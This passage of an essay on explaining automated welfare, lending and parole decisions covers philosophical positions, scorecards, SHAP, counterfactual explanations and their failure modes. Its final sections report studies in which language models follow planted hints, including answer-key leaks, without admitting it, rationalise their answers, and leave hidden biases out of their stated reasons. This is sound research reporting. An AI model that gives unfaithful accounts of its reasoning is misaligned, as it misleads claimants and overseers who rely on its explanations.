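The human review available in this example might reverse a rejection, but it wouldn't help her decide how to spend the years before she applies. For that, she needs to know which differences between applicants reliably change the result. She doesn't need to know how the software works internally, just as someone can learn what a volume switch does without understanding the circuit behind it.

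The planning argument is weaker for benefit claimants, because few honest people need to plan their lives around a fraud detector, except perhaps by keeping receipts. Claimants' case for an explanation depends more on their need to correct mistakes and understand what happened to them.

The table applies these views to the welfare office. None of them makes it essential that a person deliver the explanation.

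| View | What the office would explain | To whom | Role for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vredenburgh | The rule, the main reasons for applying it and how people can generally meet it | The claimant | Experts may help to explain |
| Lazar | The rules, the evidence, whether decisions are consistent and robust, and who is responsible | Mainly the public or its representatives | Someone must be accountable |
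| Rubel and colleagues | What the claimant needs to correct the decision or understand it | The claimant or her advocate | Someone should check the decision if the grounds must stay secret |
| Vaassen | Which changes in a claimant's circumstances would reliably change the result | Anyone the decision may affect, ideally in advance | None in particular |

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

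Doctors often use treatments without fully understanding why they work. Alex John London, whose argument Lazar and Vaassen both discuss, thinks medicine is right to accept this. If trials show that a mysterious treatment works better than a well-understood one, most patients would choose the mysterious one. Perhaps people should also prefer an accurate decision to one somebody can explain.

Lazar replies that this would also justify rule by a wise and kind dictator. Such a dictator might make excellent decisions, but people would still have a good reason to overthrow him. He also argues that medicine differs from most uses of AI to exercise power in three ways: trials can measure whether a treatment works, patients have good reasons to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient want the same result.

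The comparison with medicine is the better reply, because someone who cares only about results can deny the point about the dictator. A welfare office often can't measure its own accuracy, since it may never learn that a claimant who didn't appeal was honest. It also saves money by stopping her benefit, so its interests conflict with hers.

Even if we accept this reply, London is partly right. If trials have shown that an opaque system diagnoses a disease well, a doctor can reasonably use it to treat a patient. But if a clinic used the system to decide which of two patients got the last bed, the patient turned away could not assume that the decision was for her benefit.

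### Asking more of machines than of people

Judges and committees are opaque too, because nobody knows exactly what goes on in their brains. As Vaassen reports, Zerilli and colleagues argue that demanding full transparency from AI would therefore hold it to a higher standard than people. An employer may tell a rejected applicant that her references were unconvincing, without explaining what happened in the committee members' brains.

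This is a good objection to demanding a complete account of a model's inner workings, but none of the philosophers discussed so far demands that. Lazar points out that officials can explain which procedures and evidence they used without analysing their private motives, and he expects the same of organisations that use AI. Vaassen's standard also applies to both human and AI decision-makers, because a committee that hides what it is looking for makes planning just as difficult as GOV-1 does.

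People can also be wrong about their own reasons. Vaassen gives the example of a committee whose unconscious bias leads it to mark down applicants with foreign-sounding names. Its members might sincerely say they were judging experience. So comparing machines with people could be a reason to raise the standard for people instead of lowering it for machines.

There is also a case for being stricter with software than with human caseworkers, because an agent could apply a bad hidden reason to a million claims, while a caseworker could apply it only to the claims she handles.

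### What explanations cost

Explaining a criterion can make it less useful. If people learn that GOV-1 favours members of debating clubs, students may join just to improve their applications, and membership will be a weaker sign of their skills. Vaassen accepts this drawback. He also accepts that explanations may help privileged applicants most, for example if the software favours graduates of expensive universities.

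Vredenburgh proposes reducing the problem by having institutions tell people what causes the desired outcome. A bank would explain what helps people repay loans, rather than which signs of reliability its software measures. This might work for loans, but it is less useful in fraud detection, where the office must deal with people trying to look honest.

Cordasco and Véliz object that requiring explanations can make decisions worse. In open-ended settings, decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go. They may have to make less accurate decisions so that they can give explanations that are true and can be independently checked. For example, the head of a research fund might recognise a promising project without being able to state a criterion that others could check. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy alone can't support a general right to explanation, although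 legality, fairness or trust may support one in particular cases.

This objection matters less for benefits, because the law sets most of the criteria in advance. *No right to an explanation* goes further and denies that people generally have a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision.

### When we already know what should count

The office can use an explanation to reject a bad decision only if it knows which grounds are acceptable. The philosopher Scott Robbins argues that if we already know which considerations should decide a case, we may not need an opaque system. We could write those considerations into ordinary software, perhaps as an interpretable model of the kind the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions.

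This is a strong argument against using opaque software to apply a known rule to known facts. But the office often doesn't know the facts. The rules may count wages as income but not repayments from a sister, and the office may not know which of these a particular transfer is. An agent that reads messages could help it find out, while ordinary software might not be able to.

The office might not need a full explanation of how the agent reached such a finding. In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) distinguishes outputs that someone can verify independently from those that no one can. A caseworker can verify that a transfer was a repayment by asking for the shopping receipt. If the agent instead calls the claimant "untrustworthy", the caseworker has no obvious way to verify that, so the office would need to know what the judgement is based on.

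*Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) advises against letting AI largely replace human decision-making and leaving people to check its outputs. It accepts opaque systems in other roles, even for high-risk decisions, if people can still explain the decisions. An agent that only collected the transfers for a caseworker to judge would meet that condition.

### Whether a person must decide

The legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that people have a right to a human decision. Much of the case for explanations is compatible with his view. Vredenburgh's argument applies to opaque bureaucracies as well as algorithms, and applicants in GOV-1 don't learn the reasons for a decision even though they can ask for another one. A caseworker who refuses to give her reasons is no more use to the claimant than an agent that can't give any. Lazar's argument does require people to be accountable, but they could be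 the officials who chose the agent and set its rules.

Rubel and colleagues come closer to supporting a right to human involvement. If the grounds for a decision must stay secret, or are too complicated for the claimant, someone else should examine them on her behalf. They also see a problem with providing human review only on request, because a job applicant might not ask for fear that the employer will think she is a troublemaker. If review were routine, she wouldn't have to ask. But the reviewer has to understand the grounds, so review fails if the agent is opaque even to experts.

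### An accurate parole system that gives no reasons

A hypothetical parole system predicts reoffending better than any board, but it outputs "release" or "refuse" and nobody can find out why. Of every 100 prisoners who would commit no further crimes, a board wrongly refuses parole to 30 and the system to only 10. The system also releases fewer people who do reoffend.

A harmless prisoner would have a better chance of release with the system than with a board, and the public would be safer. Rejecting the system means that more harmless people will stay in prison, which is a serious harm and the best reason to agree with London.

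But suppose that, unknown to anyone, the system relies heavily on family visits. Prisoners whose mothers visit them reoffend less often, so relying on visits makes its predictions more accurate. It also means that a man may stay in prison partly because his mother is dead. The accuracy figures would not reveal this or show that the state was justified in holding him for that reason.

The prisoner would have other complaints even if the hidden grounds were good. He doesn't know whether finishing a course or finding somewhere to live would help his next application, the problem Vredenburgh and Vaassen emphasise. He also can't understand why he is still in prison. The public can't tell whether the system uses grounds the law forbids.

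One compromise would be to let the system grant prisoners release but not refuse it. A board would decide the remaining cases and give its own reasons. It would not help to have the board sign the system's refusals and make up plausible reasons for them. Using the board to decide would lose some accuracy, because it would make mistakes that the system would have avoided. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on its size. Even Lazar allows that a sufficiently important aim can outweigh the demands of legitimacy, and preventing hundreds of murders might be one.

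### An unfair rule that everyone understands

Suppose a welfare office refuses housing benefit to anyone whose parents ever claimed it, under a rule Parliament passed after a public debate. The office writes to an applicant and accurately explains what the rule is, when her mother claimed the benefit, and that the rule exists because claimants' children tend to need support for longer. A clerk patiently answers her questions.

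The rule is still unfair, because it penalises her for something she didn't do and can't change. A clearer letter would not make it fairer, and neither would human review, since a caseworker would find that the office had applied the rule correctly.

The arguments for explanation are all compatible with this. Vaassen treats fairness and transparency as separate requirements. Lazar thinks that power needs a justified aim as well as proper procedures, and that people may need explanations most when a decision is unjustified. Rubel and colleagues ask whether people could reasonably endorse a system, and count it against the system if its decisions about them depend on factors they are not responsible for.

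With the explanation, the applicant at least knows what to fight. She can find other people whom the office refused for the same reason, and they can challenge the rule in court or campaign to repeal it. If the parole system secretly penalised prisoners whose fathers had been in prison, those prisoners would not know what to fight. An auditor could compare otherwise similar prisoners whose fathers had and had not been in prison, but only if she thought to check their fathers' records.

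## What counts as an explanation of a decision

The letter about the housing benefit rule explained the decision well, even though the decision was bad. An explanation shows why the office decided as it did, while a justification gives grounds for thinking it decided well. A decision can also be justified when nobody can explain it. For example, a lender may be right to refuse a loan to someone who could never repay it, even if nobody at the lender can find out what its software relied on.

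A description of a system is different from an explanation of a decision. A lender's website may truthfully say that its software considers income, debts and payment history, but an applicant it refused can't tell from this which of them counted against her. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argue that the GDPR mostly requires only this general overview, which a company can put in its privacy notice before it has decided anything. They want companies to explain individual decisions too, so that people can understand a decision, contest it, or learn what would get them a different result next time.

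### Three tests

A useful explanation must accurately describe what produced the decision. The person affected must also be able to understand it and act on it, by correcting a mistake, challenging the decision or changing something before applying again.

An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail the others. Wachter and colleagues built a small neural network with 941 adjustable numbers, called weights. If a lender used such a network and printed every weight, the explanation would be faithful, but no applicant could follow it. "Your income was too low" is easy to follow, but it is unfaithful if the software refused the applicant because of her postcode. "You are 19" may be both faithful and clear, but the applicant can only wait or complain of age discrimination.

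Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to check, because an unfaithful explanation can look just like a faithful one. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to an opaque model after the decision, often a simpler model that imitates it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that an imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about one person in ten, and nobody knows which people those are.

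Even an imitation that matched all of the original model's predictions could give the wrong reasons for them. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race in the data. An imitation that used race could make nearly the same predictions. The explanation drawn from it would be that a man is high-risk because he is Black, although the original never used his race. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted its own model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Her criticism doesn't affect ProPublica's count of false alarms, which was based on COMPAS's results and not on how it produced them.

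### Scorecards

An interpretable model avoids this problem because it is simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. Rudin's example is a scorecard that predicts whether police will arrest someone within three years of release from prison. It adds one point for at least two earlier arrests, another for a longer record, one for arrests under local ordinances, and one for being 18 to 24 on release. It subtracts a point for being 40 or older.

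| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A man released at 24 with no earlier arrests scores 1, for an estimated risk of 50%. At 25 he would score 0, for a risk of 26.9%. He can do this calculation himself, and it is a faithful explanation because it is the same calculation that produced his score. He can't change his age or his record, but he can check whether a clerk counted his arrests correctly. He can also object that one birthday should not nearly halve anyone's estimated risk.

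An algorithm chose the items and points on this card from past cases. Rudin describes a similar method for short lists of if-then rules, which looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ (lambda) is the penalty for each rule in the list. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 1% of the past cases. Finding the best list is hard because there are so many possible lists, but Rudin reports that an algorithm called CORELS found the best one in under a minute for data on defendants in Broward County, Florida.

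### Reason codes

Lenders use scorecards too, but applicants usually don't see the whole card. A refused applicant may get a few standard phrases, called reason codes, such as "level of debt". Some countries require these by law. A lender can derive them by comparing the applicant's points on each item with a benchmark. In this invented example, the pass mark is 80 and the applicant scores 65.

| Item | Her points | Maximum | Average among approved applicants |
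|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 25 | 40 | 32 |
| Debt | 10 | 35 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 40 | 15 |
| Missed payments | 20 | 25 | 23 |

Compared with the maximum, she lost most on credit history (30 points) and debt (25). Compared with approved applicants, she lost most on debt (15) and income (7), while credit history came third (5) because most of them had short histories too. If the lender sends two reasons, debt will be one of them, and the lender's choice of benchmark determines whether the other is credit history or income. The comparison with approved applicants is probably more useful to her, since she wants to know why they got loans and she didn't.

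Neither benchmark tells her how much less debt would have been enough. She could work that out if she had the card.

Rudin suggests another kind of model whose decisions can be explained briefly. It refuses a loan if any one of its conditions holds, for example if the applicant has a recent late payment and a high share of late payments overall. Even if the model contains hundreds of conditions, the lender can show the applicant one that she met, which was enough for the refusal. But she may have met others as well, so fixing that one might not get her the loan.

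### Shapley values

On a scorecard, each item adds its own points. In a more complex model, the effect of debt may depend on income, so there is no obvious way to say how much each contributed. Shapley values, from game theory, were designed to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applies them to a model's inputs and calls the result SHAP.

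Suppose a woman applies for a loan. Her only income is a disability pension of £18,000 a year, and she owes £9,000. The lender's model uses only income and debt to estimate her chance of approval.

| Facts supplied to the model | Chance of approval |
|---|---|
| None (the average for all applicants) | 50% |
| Her income | 40% |
| Her debt | 30% |
| Both | 10% |

If the lender supplies her income first, the income lowers her chance by 10 points, from 50% to 40%, and her debt then lowers it by another 30. If it supplies her debt first, the debt lowers her chance by 20 points and her income lowers it by another 20. Each factor's Shapley value is its average effect over both orders, which is −15 points for income and −25 for debt. These add up to −40 points, the difference between the average applicant's 50% chance and her 10%.

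The general formula for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of inputs in that set, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only those inputs are known. The sum (Σ) covers every possible S, including the empty set. An exclamation mark means multiplying all the whole numbers up to that number, and 0! is 1. With two inputs, both weights are ½:

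- Income: ½ × (40 − 50) + ½ × (10 − 30) = −15
- Debt: ½ × (30 − 50) + ½ × (10 − 40) = −25

Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that explain a model's output as a sum of contributions from its inputs, only Shapley values have three properties. The contributions add up to the output, and a missing input contributes nothing. If the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before to every combination of other inputs, that input's contribution doesn't fall.

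Exact Shapley values take a lot of computing. Two inputs have four combinations, but 20 have more than a million, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. It also has to fill in the inputs each combination leaves out. A common shortcut treats the inputs as independent. This could combine this woman's £18,000 income with someone else's £400,000 mortgage, so her explanation would depend partly on the model's output for an applicant who doesn't exist.

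### Counterfactual explanations

The woman may care less about how she compares with the average than about what would get her the loan. A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change in her data that would have changed the result. Wachter and colleagues find it by searching for the altered data x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is her actual data, f is the model and y′ is the result she wants. The first part penalises missing that result, and d measures how far the altered data are from her own. The search starts with a small λ and increases it until the model's output is close enough to y′.

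The result depends on how d measures distance, since £1,000 of income isn't necessarily comparable to £1,000 of debt. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each input by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how much that input typically varies between people, and add up the results. Suppose this is £8,000 for income and £3,000 for debt, and two changes would each raise her chance from 10% to 50%:

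- Income of £26,000 instead of £18,000: distance 8,000 ÷ 8,000 = 1
- Debt of £3,000 instead of £9,000: distance 6,000 ÷ 3,000 = 2

If λ is 1, changing nothing scores 1 × (0.1 − 0.5)² = 0.16, which is lower than the score for either change but leaves her without a loan. If λ is 10, changing nothing scores 1.6, so the higher income has the lowest score, 1. The lender would tell her that it would have approved her if her income had been £26,000.

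This is true, but she can't raise her disability pension. She might be able to pay off £6,000 of debt over a few years, but the search rejected that option only because debts vary less than incomes among other applicants. Rudin similarly objects that the best change is the one easiest for the particular person, and the lender rarely knows which one that is. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which would let the woman choose the one about debt.

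Even a change she can't make may help her contest the decision. If she earned £27,000 and the letter stated that £26,000 would have been enough, she would know that the lender had the wrong figure. Wachter and colleagues also trained their small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. The counterfactuals for Black students with below-average predictions included changing their race to white, which showed that the predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't prove that race was irrelevant, because it shows only some of the things a decision depended on.

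Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by entering the altered data. The counterfactual is faithful in a limited sense, because it accurately describes how the model behaves but does not fully explain why. It can also go out of date if the lender changes the model while the applicant is still paying off the debt.

### How post hoc explanations fail

LIME, a widely used alternative to SHAP, makes small changes to one person's data, records how the model's output changes and fits a simple formula to the results. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that models deciding only by race or gender could be built so that both tools often gave innocent-looking explanations. Researchers have since proposed defences, such as *SHLIME* (2025), but a regulator investigating discrimination would still need to audit the model's decisions for whole groups.

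Even honest lenders can struggle to explain a decision, because explanation methods often disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work, and 21 had encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy appear as a reason to refuse a loan in one explanation and as a reason to approve it in another.

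Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. The methods tended to disagree more on credit data with 20 inputs than on COMPAS data with seven, and they disagreed severely on news articles, where each word was an input. When most pairs of methods ranked the 11 most important words in an article, fewer than 10% of the words had the same rank in both lists. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP largely agreed when they ranked whole regions of a picture, while some other methods disagreed almost completely about individual pixels.

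Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may answer different questions. One may measure what happens if the woman's debt changes slightly, while the other compares her debt with the average. A lender can't tell her which explanation to use unless it knows which question she is asking. In 86% of responses to a separate survey by Krishna and colleagues, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to settle the conflict.

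*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods of explaining their decisions agree more often. This would make the explanations less confusing, but they could still all be misleading in the same way.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some of these methods can't reliably answer the woman's question. The theorem covers methods, such as SHAP, that have two properties. The contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. If the model simply adds up separate effects, each input's contribution depends only on its own effect.

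Suppose a simpler model uses only debt, the average chance of approval is 50%, and hers is 25%. The Shapley value of her debt is then −25 percentage points, whatever the model predicts for people with other amounts of debt. In one model, paying off £1,000 might raise her chance to 30%. In another with the same average, it might lower her chance to 20%, perhaps because people who owed £8,000 happened to default more often in the past. The Shapley value is the same in both models, so she can't use it to decide whether to pay off the £1,000.

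The theorem extends this to any model flexible enough to bend in this way, which includes most neural networks. If a rule for interpreting the values is guaranteed to recognise helpful changes at least 70% of the time, its guaranteed rate for recognising harmful ones can be no higher than 30%, which is no better than guessing with a weighted coin.

This result describes the worst case, and Shapley values do give the right direction for linear models, in which each extra pound always has the same effect. But in experiments with neural networks on real data, Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP was close to random guessing at telling whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether changing it slightly would affect the output at all. LIME and other methods that look only at small changes sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

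Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with different inputs. The lender could enter debts of £8,000, £7,000 and so on, and tell the woman how her chance changes. This answers her question directly, and anyone who can run SHAP on the model can do it.

Strongly correlated inputs cause another problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims to prove that no ranking of such inputs by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, if income and rent usually rise together, two equally accurate models might rely on different ones. The main reason for refusing someone a loan could then change from income to rent when the lender retrains its model, even though the applicant's circumstances are the same.

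### Whether simple models are less accurate

Lenders could avoid most of these problems by using interpretable models, if those models are as accurate as opaque ones. Rudin argues that they usually are, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a table of incomes and debts. She says she has not yet found a high-stakes decision that needs an opaque model.

Her best-known example is a list of three rules. It predicts that police will arrest a defendant within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. On data from Broward County, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If staff mistype 1% of those factors, about 73% (1 − 0.99^130) of defendants will have at least one error in their data. The list uses only age, sex and earlier offences,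 so staff have far fewer chances to make a typing error.

This is strong evidence against buying COMPAS, but weaker evidence about opaque models in general. Rudin notes that COMPAS did not come from a standard machine learning algorithm, and it is opaque mainly because it is secret. A three-rule list could match COMPAS and still do worse than a good neural network.

Rudin's evidence from lending is more relevant. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead and won a prize, and she reports no difference in performance between the two kinds. She also worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, where the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. Understanding the models helped her team find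 mistakes in the data, and fixing those mistakes improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

Rudin also argues on theoretical grounds that many problems have a large number of different models that are almost equally accurate, and that if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. This makes it plausible that simple, accurate models are common, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for any particular decision.

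Recent results partly support her. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets using macro F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1 that gives each category equal weight. On five datasets, the better of two traditional interpretable models, logistic regression and a decision tree, came within 0.05 of XGBoost, a popular opaque method. On the other two, it trailed by about 0.10 and 0.19, which would be a serious loss in a welfare office. A new neural network designed to be interpretable came within 0.02 of XGBoost on six datasets and trailed by 0.06 on the seventh.

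*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) reports an even smaller accuracy gap. Its model predicts each outcome as a weighted average of past outcomes and shows the weight of each past case. Across 55 datasets, it was right 82.88% of the time, within 0.2% of TabICL, the opaque model it adapts. But it is less interpretable than a scorecard, because an applicant could learn which earlier borrowers the model treated as similar to her, but not necessarily why.

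*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a study of 16 tasks in drug research, in which opaque models were more accurate than interpretable ones, but the difference was limited. It also describes a study of public policy decisions that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but found that interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain. For example, a decision tree with hundreds of branches may count as interpretable and still be no help to a claimant.

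Interpretable models can also take more work to build. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce especially simple structures took much longer to train. Rudin accepts the extra work because she thinks the consequences of a flawed high-stakes model are worse.

A lender can build both a scorecard and an opaque model and compare their accuracy on its own data, rather than assume that it does or doesn't need the opaque one. Rudin suggests that the law could require organisations introducing opaque models to report how accurate interpretable ones were. Even a gap of 0.2 percentage points in accuracy would mean 2,000 more wrong decisions in a million claims. A less accurate interpretable model could still be the better choice if it let claimants and caseworkers find more than 2,000 errors that they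 would otherwise have missed.

### Why these methods don't suit agents

All four methods work best with a fixed list of inputs. The loan model always receives an income and a debt, so the lender can change one and see whether the result changes. The benefit agent has no such list because it chooses its evidence as it works.

Shapley values require leaving out each input. If the office hides one message from the agent, the agent may search somewhere else and find different evidence, so comparing the two runs no longer isolates the effect of that message. An agent may also take different steps each time it handles the same case, so the office would need many runs to tell a real effect from chance. Even if the office treated 300 messages as a fixed list, it would have 2^300 combinations to test. It could group the messages or take a sample, but the results would then depend on how it did so.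 The severe disagreement that Krishna and colleagues found for news articles is also a bad sign for explanations of decisions based on text.

Counterfactuals have a different problem with text. The smallest change that keeps the claimant's benefit might be deleting the word "shift" from a message about looking after her mother on the night shift. Knowing this could help her show that the agent misread the message, but it is useless as advice because she has already sent the message. The change may also make no sense. Wachter and colleagues note that barely visible changes to an image may completely change a model's output, and they think counterfactuals need more research before anyone can rely on them for such complex data. Tiny changes in wording could plausibly affect an agent in a similar way.

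For scorecards and reason codes, someone has to decide in advance what counts. That is sometimes possible with text. The records in Rudin's electricity project included written repair reports, and her team still found that simple models with meaningful inputs were the most accurate. But her team was predicting one kind of event and could refine the inputs over time. A welfare office can't list every innocent reason one person might send money to another.

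The office could have the agent fill in a form with fixed entries, such as "undeclared wages per month", and then apply a published rule to those entries to make the decision. The claimant would then get a faithful explanation of the last step: the office stopped her benefit because the form recorded £400 of undeclared wages. But she objects that the £400 came from her sister, and the rule doesn't show why the agent recorded it as wages. The office could ask the agent, which would answer in plain English, but the answer might not be true.

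## Whether an AI agent's own account of its reasons is true

Suppose the benefit agent sends the claimant a letter saying the office stopped her benefit because she received £400 a month in undeclared wages. The letter is clear, and her bank statements do show £400 arriving each month. But a language model writes reasons the way it writes any other text, by predicting likely words, so a convincing letter is not evidence that those reasons produced the decision. A message about a night shift may have influenced the decision far more, and the letter may not mention it.

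The office may also have the agent's chain of thought, the text in which a language model writes out steps before it answers. Developers train "reasoning models" to write long ones. This text may not be an accurate record of how the model decided, but many researchers treat it as one. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also treated it as a way to interpret the model. In medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

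### Planting a hint

Researchers usually can't see what caused a model's answer, so the standard test supplies a cause they already know about. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, say B. Then they ask it again with a hint in the prompt, such as a line claiming that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the professor. The faithfulness rate is

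switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switched answers

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they planted cues, such as an answer attributed to an expert, that changed models' answers without appearing in the reasoning.

Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied the test to two reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. According to Young, when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so a long, careful-looking explanation is not necessarily a faithful one. Rewarding the models for correct answers during further training made them a little more faithful, but the improvement levelled off. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*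 (2026) describes cases in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hint while using one.

Young then ran the test on 12 openly available reasoning models with 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Another language model judged whether each chain of thought openly relied on the hint.

| Kind of hint | What the prompt claimed | Switched answers | Reasoning mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
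| Consistency | The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Authority | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags attached to the question contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access | This answer comes from a break-in to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

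The models most often failed to mention the two kinds of hint that a welfare file is most likely to contain. A previous fraud flag resembles the consistency hint, and a manager's note that a claim "looks wrong" resembles the professor's opinion.

The overall rate was 69.7%, but it ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% between models, and larger models were not reliably better. A different judging method raised the overall rate to 82.6% and the rate for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. DeepSeek-R1 scored about 75%, almost twice its earlier result, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, a looser definition of mentioning them and possible updates to the model. A buyer would therefore learn very little from a vendor's claim that its agent is "90% faithful".

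The claimant would normally receive only the final text. In a rougher count based on keywords, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. The prompts asked the models to select an answer, not write a letter of reasons, so some of this gap is unsurprising. Still, the office could check the agent's letter against its chain of thought. If the reasoning relies on the night-shift message and the letter doesn't mention it, the letter is at least incomplete.

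Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, giving a plausible argument each time. Reasoning models did better than other models but still gave some unfaithful explanations.

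### Medical answers

Medical files often contain hints, such as a suspected diagnosis named in a referral letter. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 100 medical exam questions and added a line naming the supposedly correct option. When that line was wrong, ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while the other two almost never did.

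The models also had to list up to five reasoning steps and quote the part of the question that each step relied on. When the researchers blacked out one quoted passage at a time, only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues see this as a sign that many steps were rationalisations. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls the method the closest thing medicine has to a test of faithfulness. But it provides weaker evidence than the hint test, because a good doctor's diagnosis might also stay the same if one of a patient's five typical symptoms were hidden.

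In a smaller part of the study, five doctors and ten laypeople rated the models' answers to 30 questions from patients. The doctors saw clear differences in quality between the models, but the laypeople rated them all about equally good. A claimant reading the agent's letter may, like the laypeople, be unable to tell a good explanation from a poor one.

An accurate agent can still give false reasons. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested models on 150 medical exam questions and found that explanations of correct answers were often less faithful than those of incorrect ones. It also found that reasoning can differ even when a model repeats an answer or several models agree. The welfare office therefore couldn't infer from a low error rate that the reasons in the agent's letters were true.

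### Loans, jobs and university places

The most relevant test for consequential decisions is by Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They had seven models decide on job interviews, loans and university admissions, and looked for influences that the models' reasoning did not cite. Their software worked in four steps:

1. A language model read a few of the files and suggested characteristics that might affect the decision, such as the applicant's religion or style of writing.
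2. It produced two versions of each file that differed, as far as possible, only in that characteristic.
3. The model under test decided both versions, and the software counted the pairs with different outcomes.
4. If those pairs leaned clearly in one direction, and the reasoning cited the characteristic in no more than 30% of them, the software reported a hidden influence.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the file gave the applicant a minority religion. Religion appeared in its reasoning for only 12.4% of the pairs of files with different outcomes. In one pair with identical finances, the model described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one file, but wrote in the other that her creditworthiness outweighed it. An applicant who received the first explanation would learn something true about her debts, but she might spend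 years paying them off even though they hadn't made the difference.

Formal language in the application raised the loan approval rates of two of Google's Gemma models by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points. All the hidden gender effects favoured women, and all the hidden racial effects favoured minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues caution that an unmentioned influence isn't necessarily unfair, and that some edits may have changed more than the intended characteristic. The loan and university files were also synthetic. Even so, the reasons these models gave regularly left out something that had affected the outcome.

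xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had fewer hidden influences, partly because it wrote openly about applicants' likely race. In some admissions cases it counted this in their favour. An honest explanation can therefore reveal a ground that the law may forbid, which is useful to an auditor but doesn't make the decision lawful.

More reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) found that reasoning removed some differences in how models treated paired cases but created others that were about five times as large per pair. None of these tests involved benefit claims, so they can't show how often a benefit agent's letters would be false.

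### Looking inside the model

Hint tests examine only what a model is given and what it writes. Researchers with access to a model's internal calculations can sometimes compare its explanation with the process that produced the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) did this for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model ran two processes in parallel. One estimated that the total was around 92, and the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95. But when asked how it had found the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

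The schoolbook method does give 95, so the explanation was a good justification of the answer, but it was a false account of how the model got there. A letter of reasons could likewise give an argument that supports the decision well but played no part in making it.

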